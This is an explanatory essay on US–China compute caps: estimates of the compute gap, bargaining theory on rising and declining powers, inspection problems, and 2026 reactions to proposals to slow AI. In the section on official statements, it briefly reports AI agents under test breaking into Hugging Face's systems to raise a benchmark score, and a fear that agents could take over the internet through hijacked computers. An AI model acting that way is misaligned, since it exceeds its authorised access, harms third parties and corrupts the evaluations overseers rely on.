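# Why a trailing AI power resists compute caps that freeze its disadvantage

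## What is a compute cap, and how far apart are the two countries?

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing power that a country, or the companies in it, may use for artificial intelligence (AI). It would work somewhat like the treaties that limited warships between the world wars and nuclear tests after 1963, in that the parties would pick something they can count, set a number and promise not to exceed it. The United States and China matter most to such a limit, and together they hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power.

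Even a cap on AI computing power that applies the same rule to both countries could leave China permanently behind, because China starts with far less. The questions are why a state in that position refuses some limits and accepts others, and whether anyone could write a cap that it would accept.

### Compute and chips

"Compute" means computing power. Most of it comes from specialised chips called accelerators. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Developers use compute to train a model, which means passing vast amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. They also need compute to run the trained model, because each answer to a user requires more computation.

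Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It equals the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that peak speed the chips reach in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. If a developer runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 percent of peak for 100 days, the total is about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Having fewer chips mostly delays a developer. A rival with 10,000 of the same chips could reach the same total, but it would need 1,000 days, and the first developer would have moved on to newer models by then.

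If compute keeps growing at its recent pace, a cap that looks generous when it is signed will soon start to bind. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 machines, the compute used for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. The leading machines now contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

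Governments that want to limit AI focus on chips because the other ingredients, training methods and data, are easy to copy and hard to count. Chips are physical objects, a handful of companies make the best ones, and using them in bulk takes large buildings with heavy power lines. The Taiwanese business reporter 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the research group Epoch AI builds its national estimates mainly from customs records, since almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in their manufacture. However, *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, raises the possibility that China could hide a large cluster of chips at an aluminium smelter or near a big hydroelectric dam, where its power use would blend in with that of heavy industry.

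### What a cap could limit

The narrowest compute cap limits a single training run, so that no one may train a model with more than, say, 10^27 FLOP. It doesn't limit the number of chips, so a country with seven times its rival's compute could still do seven times as many permitted runs, or use the surplus for experiments and for serving customers. A broader cap limits the national stock, meaning all the AI computing power that a country's firms and government hold at one time.

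A third option is to limit the electrical power of data centres, the buildings that house the chips. Power is a convenient proxy for compute because substations and cooling plants are easy to see from above. But Cottier and Bye (2026) point out in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that the chips of Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, lag Nvidia's in both efficiency and performance. The same power limit would therefore give China less computation than the United States.

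The parties could also limit growth. If each side may add 10 percent a year, the ratio between them stays the same but the absolute gap widens every year, whereas letting each add the same number of chips keeps the absolute gap constant and slowly shrinks the ratio.

Once the parties agree on what to count, they can set the limits in three basic ways. A freeze holds each side at the amount it has when the agreement begins. If the United States has 70 units of compute and China has 10, which is close to recent estimates, they stay at 70 and 10 for as long as the agreement lasts. A ratio limit gives the parties fixed unequal shares. The 1922 naval treaty, for example, allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States, and the same ratio in compute might mean 100 units for one side and 60 for the other. A common ceiling sets the same maximum for both sides, regardless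 of how much each has today.

With a common ceiling of 100 units, the United States would have headroom, or room to grow, of 30 units and China of 90. If both grew at the recent world rate, the United States would reach the ceiling in under four months and China in just under two years. The estimate for China assumes it can get enough chips. Without them, it could stay far below the common ceiling for years.

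### How large the gap is

Published figures for the American lead range from about 2:1 to about 14:1. They conflict less than that range suggests, because they count different things.

The simplest way to measure the gap is to count chips. CSIS forecast that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators and China 4.6 million, or roughly three to one. The forecast uses data from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, and omits smuggled chips and chips Chinese companies rent abroad. It also counts every accelerator equally, although about 2.7 million of China's were Nvidia models modified for the Chinese market to satisfy US rules, and the rest were Huawei's.

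The gap is about twice as wide when measured by the chips' performance rather than their number. Epoch AI's estimates of October 2026, as 何 reports them, give China about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of their performance, so the average chip in China does little more than half the work of the average chip worldwide. The United States acquired 72 percent of the AI compute that came into use from 2022 onwards, which puts the ratio near seven to one. World capacity grows so fast that chips from before 2022 hardly affect the total. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* gave shares of 74 and 14 percent for mid-2025, closer to five to one. These two ratios may rest on different methods, so the difference between them is not a reliable sign of a trend. Epoch AI's own series is better evidence that the gap is widening,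 since the American share of new compute was 78 percent in the first half of 2026, above the average for the whole period.

Operations per second measure only part of a chip's performance. A chip also has to move data between its memory and its computing units. The speed of that movement, called memory bandwidth, matters especially for running models on long inputs. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Nvidia's B200 has almost double the bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C, but that Chinese chips have been closing the bandwidth gap. The gap between the two countries may therefore be different for training models than for running them.

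The gap between the two countries looks smallest in estimates that count the broadest categories of computing. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks data centres building by building and estimates that by the end of 2026 the United States will have 56 gigawatts of capacity and China more than 24. That is a lead of little more than two to one, but power capacity does not measure the quality of the chips inside. The paper also reports that earlier published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of fifteen, which shows how poor the information has been. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave a similar ratio, with 21 percent of "global computing capacity" in China and 46 percent in the United States, according to *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global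 Times*. Without a definition of that phrase, which may well include ordinary servers, Wu's figures should not be compared with estimates of AI chips alone.

The most recent national comparison, *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It projects a US lead of six or seven to one around 2027 if Washington does not tighten its controls much further, and twelve to one with strict enforcement. Its projections for 2030 range from three to one, if Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips and China's own factories do well, to seventeen to one, if Washington is strict and the factories do badly. These are scenarios, and their exact numbers are not very reliable, but they show how much the gap depends on decisions in Washington. This is one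 reason Beijing might hesitate to sign anything that takes the gap of a given year as its baseline.

The gap is largest between individual sites. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye estimate from satellite images and public documents that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Horinger has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment, and they expect it to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

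Analysts disagree about whether compute at a single site or the national total matters more, which affects what a cap should count. CSIS argues against focusing on totals, because China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the best American training runs. CSIS thought China could already assemble the 100,000 or so chips that the largest runs then used, and could later assemble several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* gives this some support. It concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably serves purposes other than such work, which leaves a determined government plenty to redirect. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) likewise holds that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any individual training run. But the largest sites keep growing. By Epoch AI's count, the record for a single site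 has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the size of the Horinger campus suggests that China has not kept up. One campus cannot settle the matter, though, particularly as CSIS cites reports that Chinese developers already spread training across several data centres.

Smuggling makes every estimate of China's total compute uncertain. Nanos, Patel, Sherman and colleagues (2026), in *No Red Flags*, calculate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, about five times the power that Horinger can devote to AI. Part of their evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records in server exports to China, because Chinese customs records where a server was made and Taiwanese customs records its first destination, often Malaysia or Indonesia. The analysts concede that some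 of these servers contain no AI chips, but the high average prices suggest that many do. Six or seven to one by performance is a fair estimate of the present gap, though the true figure may be somewhat lower.

### Limits that one side imposes

US export controls are partly responsible for the gap. In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, described two waves of these controls. The first Trump administration stopped TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, from making Huawei's chips, and kept the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, out of China. Then in October 2022 and October 2023 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes these rules, wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export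 Controls* (2023) that their purpose was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. In 2024 BIS extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

The export controls keep Nvidia's best products from Chinese buyers and hold back domestic substitutes, so Huawei's chip output still amounts to roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's in total computing power, according to an estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). China also trails because its companies spend less. Chan contrasts the $53 billion that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Without any controls, China would probably still be behind, but by less.

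The United States has also changed its chip export rules repeatedly. In 2025 it announced a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, reversed it within months, and in December approved sales of the far stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue, according to the Atlantic Council. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register text was that total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. This is a ratio limit in form, but the United States set it unilaterally. In November BIS (2026) tightened the rules again to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the controls by renting chips in third countries. Data centres that provide "significant" computing power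 to such companies now need a licence, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

These controls don't restrain the United States or require China's consent. Because Beijing has promised nothing, a Chinese firm that obtains a smuggled chip breaks an American rule but not a commitment by its own government. Beijing also remains free to build up a domestic industry until the controls no longer matter. An agreed cap would bind both countries. China would have a say in the terms and might get something in return, such as access to better chips, but it would have to sign the agreement and probably consent to inspections. If the cap were a freeze, Beijing would be agreeing in writing to a disadvantage it is now spending heavily to escape.

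## Why would a state that is behind refuse a limit that binds both sides?

A government deciding whether to accept a compute cap compares how it expects to fare with the cap and without it, so the current gap is only part of the decision. Of two countries with the same number of chips on the day of signing, one that expects to catch up with the leader could reasonably refuse the cap, while one that expects to fall further behind could reasonably accept it.

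### The acceptance condition

Let c be the trailing side's compute as a share of the leader's under the cap, at whatever future date the government cares about. Let n be the share it expects at the same date with no cap. V(c) and V(n) stand for what those shares are worth to it in military strength, economic growth and influence. D is the value it puts on reducing a danger that both countries share, such as the danger of building a system nobody can control, plus the money it saves by racing less. The trailing state should accept if

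V(c) + D ≥ V(n)

A trailing state should sign only if the safety and savings are worth at least as much to it as the position it gives up. If n is smaller than c, it gives up nothing and should sign even if it thinks AI is harmless.

In some accounts, the result depends almost entirely on D. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that could both pause work on more capable systems while continuing safety research. Gan borrows a scenario in which development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, so a pause is worth a great deal to both. The figure is an illustration, not an estimate. For a trailing state, the more important assumption is that a pause preserves each country's share of strategic control, which amounts to setting V(c) equal to V(n). A government that expects to gain ground would not agree that it loses nothing by pausing.

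### Expected growth matters more than present rank

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and doubles its stock every year, while the trailing side starts with 10. That starting ratio is close to the present one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one, somewhat above the six or seven to one that Epoch AI's figures suggest. A freeze would hold the trailing side at 10 percent of the leader's stock. Without a freeze, that percentage would depend on how fast the trailing side grows.

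| Year | Leader | Trailing side, tripling yearly | Share of leader's stock | Trailing side, growing 1.5 times yearly | Share of leader's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 15 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 400 | 90 | 22.5% | 22.5 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 800 | 270 | 34% | 33.75 | 4.2% |

Suppose the trailing side starts with 10 units of compute to the leader's 100, and the leader doubles every year. If the trailing side triples every year, after three years it has 270 units to the leader's 800, or 34 percent as much. A freeze at 10 percent would leave it with less than a third of that. If it grows only 1.5 times a year, it falls to about 4 percent of the leader's total, and the freeze would more than double its position. Both paths are plausible. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 would put China anywhere between 6 and 33 percent of the American total.

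No government knows whether it is on the slow or the fast growth path. Suppose that each percentage point of share is worth one unit of value, and leave D aside. Signing then gains the trailing side about 6 points if its growth would have been slow and loses it about 24 if its growth would have been fast. It should therefore refuse if it thinks the chance of fast growth is more than about one in five, so a country can be fairly pessimistic about its chip industry and still have good reason not to sign.

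A cap may also become a greater disadvantage over time. Parrack argues that as AI improves, compute converts increasingly into speed and manpower, because more chips can run more AI researchers and workers. If that is right, the share of the world's chips that a trailing state gives up will be worth more in 2030 than it is now.

On the fast path, the trailing side would have 7,290 units by the sixth year and the leader 6,400, even though the gap between them widens from 90 units to 530 in the first three years. A minister who watched only the absolute gap might wrongly conclude that the race was going badly and that a freeze would help.

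The leader makes the same comparison with the gains and losses reversed. If both governments share one forecast and value position equally, whatever one gains in position the other loses, so only D, the value of reducing the shared danger, can make a deal worthwhile for both. Say D is worth 5 points to each. If both expect the trailing side to triple yearly, it would accept any share above about 29 percent, and the leader would let it have any share below about 39 percent. A freeze at 10 percent is far below that range, so the trailing side refuses. If both expect the trailing side to grow slowly, it would accept the freeze, but the leader would refuse, because it expects to be 24 times as large as the trailing side without a treaty and D is slightly too small to make up the difference. Both might accept the freeze if D were much larger for each of them, or if the trailing side expected less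 growth for itself than the leader expected of it.

Two states may fail to reach an agreement even when one exists that would suit both. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* draws on Thomas Schelling, the economist who founded much of modern arms-control theory, to describe the tension between the shared benefits of cooperating and each side's wish for the best terms. If one side holds out for 39 percent and the other for 29, both can end up with nothing.

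The leader can also try to make its rival more willing to accept a cap by making the future without one worse. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, assume that Beijing will reject any deal that leaves China permanently second, and they want Washington to threaten "throttling" to get Beijing to accept a mutual deal. Washington's November rules against renting chips abroad are one way to apply this pressure. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, cites reports from the same month that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was restricting its free users to save computing power.

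In the example, pushing the trailing side from the fast path to the slow one changes its answer from no to yes. But the squeeze also removes much of the leader's own reason to sign. The squeeze works as a bargaining tool only if the trailing state believes the leader will stop squeezing once there is a treaty.

### Why neither side can rely on promises

A rising state might offer a compromise: let it grow for now, and it will stop at parity. The political scientist James Fearon explained why a leader would doubt such an offer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considers two states that bargain repeatedly over something they both want. One of them, A, has a probability p₁ of winning a war today and a higher probability p₂ from the next period onward. Both know these numbers. War destroys value, so there is always some peaceful division that both would prefer. But once A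 is stronger it will demand more, and nobody can hold it to an earlier promise. Its rival B, looking ahead, does better to attack now if

δp₂ − p₁ > k(1 − δ)²

Here δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the states care about the next period compared with this one, and k is B's cost of fighting. Roughly, B attacks if its expected decline is large relative to k. B may attack because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept, even if it does not fear that A will attack it later.

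Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in coups, civil wars and disputes over public policy. In all of them a party that is strong for the moment can use some costly form of power to lock in a share before its advantage goes. Bargaining fails if power shifts by more, from one period to the next, than the bargaining surplus, meaning what there is to divide minus what each side could secure on its own. For a war between states that care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition reduces to

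Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough to make the declining state fight. If war destroys half or more, no rise is large enough.

That last result bears on the United States and China. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the race could tempt states into war. Two nuclear powers have a strong reason not to fight, because a war would be so destructive. But a leader that expects to decline can try to lock in its position without war, through export controls or a freeze. A freeze would turn a temporary lead of ten to one into a legal entitlement. The leader has most reason to want one when it expects its rival to catch up, which is also when the rival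 has most reason to refuse. In the example, the growing state would not have to act on a promise to stop at parity until the sixth year, when it had just become the stronger party and had the least need to keep its word.

The trailing state also has reason to doubt the leader's promises. Suppose the leader offers a five-year freeze and promises to lift its export controls afterward and let its rival expand. If the trailing state stops building chip factories in the meantime, it will have less to bargain with when the five years are up. It could also fall further behind during the freeze. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could enforce limits on their own use, notes that caps on inputs don't stop algorithmic progress, and the state with more compute can devote more of it to that progress.

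One solution Fearon mentions is for a rising state to give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they compensated one another with territory. In a compute deal, the leader could similarly hand over chips on signing, since that would not depend on anyone's later good faith.

However, a more equal division of compute makes cheating more dangerous. Gan's follower begins six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped. If it began equally far behind but had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Chips also keep accumulating during Gan's pause, so the time available to respond to a secret restart shrinks from 12 months to under 6 within two years. The agreement remains worth keeping only until about month 19. Halving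 the cost of monitoring extends that to about month 32, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

### What inspectors would learn

Inspection has a cost that Gan's model leaves out. Inspectors who come to count chips will see other things too. If M is the harm a state expects from what they learn, the condition becomes

V(c) + D − M ≥ V(n)

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put this problem at the centre of arms control. In their model, one state might arm and another wants assurance that it is not arming. Monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of openness meets both conditions, there is no deal. Without this trade-off, the model always allows a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because a state with nothing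 else to hide can allow as much monitoring as the deal needs. An appendix shows that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

The historical cases fit the model well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. They did not limit air forces, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon switch to bombers, and it would have taken inspectors to tell which it was making. Britain resisted such inspections because its war stocks had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspections even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that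 ran his personal security, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him.

The cases suggest that inspection is riskiest for states whose weakness is secret and for states that keep much else secret, which are not always the weaker side. Britain had a weakness to hide because it was a great power with bare stockpiles. The United States rejected inspections in the same years partly because Japan might have learned too much about American defences in the Philippines.

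China has reason to worry about having its chips counted. Outsiders can only estimate how much compute it has and how much of that is smuggled. From a proper count, Washington would learn how many restricted chips China has, perhaps how they got there, and how far its factories fall short, all of which would help the United States tighten its export controls. A count would reveal less about the United States, because American firms already publish much more about their data centres. Inspecting what the chips are doing could be riskier for the United States, since the most valuable training methods may well be American.

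Inspections can be designed to reveal less about the weapons a treaty permits. In the negotiations that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first asked for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled on narrower measures, including a sensor at one factory that would detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

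Nobody yet knows whether a similar device would work for AI. A large data centre is about as easy to spot as a battleship under construction, but the work inside it may be commercial, scientific or military, as the output of an aircraft factory was in the 1930s. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI falls into an arms-control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that checking a limit would expose both military and economic secrets.

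### When the winner might win for good

So far V has risen smoothly, with a little more compute worth a little more. Some people instead expect the first country to build a sufficiently powerful system to gain a permanent advantage. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that there may then be no possible bargain. Some nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other would remain its equal and could destroy it. A race for a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for agreement.

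Daley considers a modest proposal in which the two countries would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping anything. He thinks both might want this if they expect development to continue, if neither thinks a short lead will become a long monopoly, and if being caught by surprise would hurt them more than secrecy would help. If the leader does expect a monopoly, the trailing state would still welcome advance notice, but the leader would refuse to give it, because warning its rival would weaken the advantage it was racing for.

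Powell's work suggests a more exact version of the claim, which is that the two sides could find a bargain but not enforce it. Even when a prize can't be divided, there are agreements that both sides prefer to a costly contest. They could, for example, draw lots with the same odds that the contest would have given them, but the loser would have to accept the draw. For AI the winner is the greater worry, since a state with a permanent monopoly could break any promise to share the benefits and nobody could punish it.

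Fearon has since questioned whether such a monopoly is possible, arguing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even very advanced AI would not let one nuclear power safely disarm another. A first strike or a missile defence would have to work almost perfectly without a realistic test, against an opponent who could use decoys, move weapons and find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, the trailing state keeps a minimum of security whatever its share of the world's compute, and ordinary bargaining can resume. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expects a monopoly will bargain as if one were coming.

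### Status, domestic politics and fear

The condition treats a state as a single decision-maker that weighs only its advantage, but governments also care about rank for its own sake. The slow path in the example offers a way to test for this. A country whose share is heading from 10 percent to 4 should accept a freeze, because it would keep a larger share. If it still refuses because the treaty would put its inferiority in writing, it is acting on a concern for rank that the condition leaves out.

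Statements of principle don't settle whether a trailing state refuses a limit out of wounded pride or because it expects to grow quickly, since they fit both motives equally well. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Chinese experts told the state-run *Global Times* that American talk of slowing down serves to preserve US "technological hegemony". *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues more broadly that China and Russia reject any stability that preserves the status quo.

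Domestic politics can change whether a state accepts a limit, even when the balance of power stays the same. Moscow had long refused inspections on security grounds, but in the 1980s, Coe and Vaynman report, its political leaders decided that the armed forces were mainly protecting their own inefficiency. The leaders then expected less harm from inspectors, and the missile treaty became possible.

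Domestic politics can also make inspections harder to agree on. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a full ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, rather than results from seismology. Opponents of a treaty can always demand more certainty, which requires more access. More access raises fears of spying, which lead to tighter restrictions and so to more doubt. Coe and Vaynman reply that opponents have this power only because inspection is risky. If it were safe, a government could give them all the access they wanted.

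The arguments supporters make for a treaty at home can also lead the other side to refuse it. Maurer (2018) finds in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that successful agreements have often served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once, because their backers wanted different things. An American president who persuaded a sceptical Congress to accept a compute freeze by presenting it as a way to stay ahead would give Beijing a reason to reject it.

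In the condition, D covers fear of the technology, but only of dangers that an agreement reduces. Rulers may also fear what their own systems could do to them. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that popes banned the crossbow, one of several weapons that political leaders have tried to suppress because they threatened their hold on power. A government with that fear might restrict AI at home whatever its rival did, and would care less about the ratio in a treaty.

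The wider historical survey is discouraging for compute caps, however, because restraint has usually succeeded with weapons that were not especially valuable, and compute is very valuable. States gave up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more terrible, because nuclear weapons were more useful.

Advanced AI could be an exception if the main danger is losing control of it, because that would threaten the country that built it as much as any enemy. The draft US–China treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a response to dangers of this sort. By September 2026, worry about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). A government that fully shared this worry would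 no longer see a larger share of the world's compute as purely a benefit, and it would lose less by being held to a smaller one.

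## What have Beijing and Washington said about slowing AI?

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments both had to respond publicly to a proposal from people inside American AI companies to slow AI down, and neither welcomed it. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Gao had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by AI company employees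 that had almost 1,400 signatures by mid-September.

### A slowdown combined with chip controls

On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was worried that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors. He also thought a more capable group of agents with the same faults as OpenAI's agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

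Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading developer would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made that difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Developers would keep training models throughout but take longer to test and secure them. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research, and wrote that the United States could do this without giving up its lead.

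Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the essay also called on Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines from being sold to China, to act against smugglers, and to curb Chinese companies' use of data centres in other countries. According to Qi, Amodei also wanted action against distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

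The two requests make sense together if one's main worry is that China will not slow down, which Amodei told CBS was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. Suppose the best American models are a year ahead of the best Chinese ones. If American developers work at half speed for a year while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks to six months. If chip controls hold Chinese developers to half speed too, the lead stays at a year, and if the controls hold them to quarter speed, it grows to 15 months.

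Beijing can make the same calculation. From its perspective, the plan would put China at a disadvantage so that the United States could be more cautious, and China could end up worse off than under a compute freeze. A freeze would at least stop both countries from adding chips. Amodei's plan would slow the improvement of models but would not limit hardware, so American companies could keep building data centres while China lost its supply of chips. China's share of the world's compute might then fall below what it would have been under a freeze.

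The timing would also worry a government that doubts American promises. Washington could tighten its export controls immediately and on its own, whereas cooperation with China depends on verification methods that are still at an early stage. Although Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in order, Beijing would still have to accept the restrictions first and trust that cooperation would follow.

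### Beijing's official reply and its commentators

Two Chinese ministries had responded by Monday, September 14. The commerce ministry took the essay as "further proof" that Washington wanted technological hegemony in AI. Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder good global governance.

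The commerce ministry objected to American motives, and Guo objected to alarm and rivalry. In the remarks that reached the press, neither discussed a limit on compute or ruled one out. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer says Beijing has rejected the idea of slowing down. He thinks the rejection probably reflects its quarrel with Washington more than a permanent stance, and could change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

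Experts quoted in the state-run *Global Times*, who do not speak for the government, argued against the slowdown in more detail. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, accused Amodei of asking for restrictions meant to hold China back while admitting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to a commercial motive, since Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thought talk of runaway AI gave American companies a face-saving excuse, because their huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

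Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, came closest to the theory of bargaining between rising and declining powers. Ma said that when staying ahead gets harder, the leader wants everyone else to slow down, which is the lock-in Powell describes. But Ma expected each American company to keep going while urging the others to stop.

About six experts quoted in one newspaper are poor evidence of what Chinese officials think in private, because the editors chose whom to quote. The articles are more useful for showing a shared assumption that China is catching up. Qi cites the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. If officials also believe China is catching up, they would expect to gain ground without an agreement and would have good reason to refuse any limit that held China in its current position. However,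 the 2.7 percent figure covers only model performance, and the gap in compute is far wider.

President Xi Jinping spoke of the dangers more directly than either ministry had. When he met Trump in Shenzhen in November, he called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control at all times, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

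This one sentence in an official account of a meeting is some evidence against the view that Beijing regards loss of control as a story Americans made up to hold China back. It is also consistent with the change of position that Singer thinks possible. But it is not a negotiating position and does not commit China to anything.

### Washington's refusal

The American government rejected the idea just as quickly. President Trump opposed a slowdown in a post on September 14. A day later, Anton Leicht, Singer's colleague at Carnegie, judged that Trump had no interest in what pacing would require of the government. Washington would have to remove legal barriers to coordination between companies, write their agreement into law so that none could defect, and then extend the arrangement to other countries. Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Leicht also noted an argument that Trump could use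 antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 15 that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the laboratories to be accountable for what they created, but he also thought it important to stay ahead of China.

Johnson's argument works only against a moratorium that the United States observes alone. If China were equally bound, neither side would gain on the other, so someone who rejects a mutual slowdown needs another reason, such as doubt that inspectors could catch cheating or confidence that the United States will pull further ahead without a deal. Bessent gave something like the second reason in November, when he said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. A leading country that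 believes this has little to gain from an agreement unless it fears the technology itself.

Several American policy analysts wanted the government to explore the idea anyway. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress two days after Amodei's essay, urged the two governments to do so at their September talks. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, suggested that they begin by agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns and by sharing AI research. This approach would spare both governments from having to accept a numerical limit before they knew its purpose.

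Leicht and Singer show that the proposal was far from a treaty text. The industry had not agreed on what "paced" development would mean. It could mean thresholds for what models can do, rules on how companies allocate their computing power, or a required balance between running existing models and developing new ones. Only the allocation rules resemble a compute cap. Companies would need a way to prove compliance with any of these, and Singer warns that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

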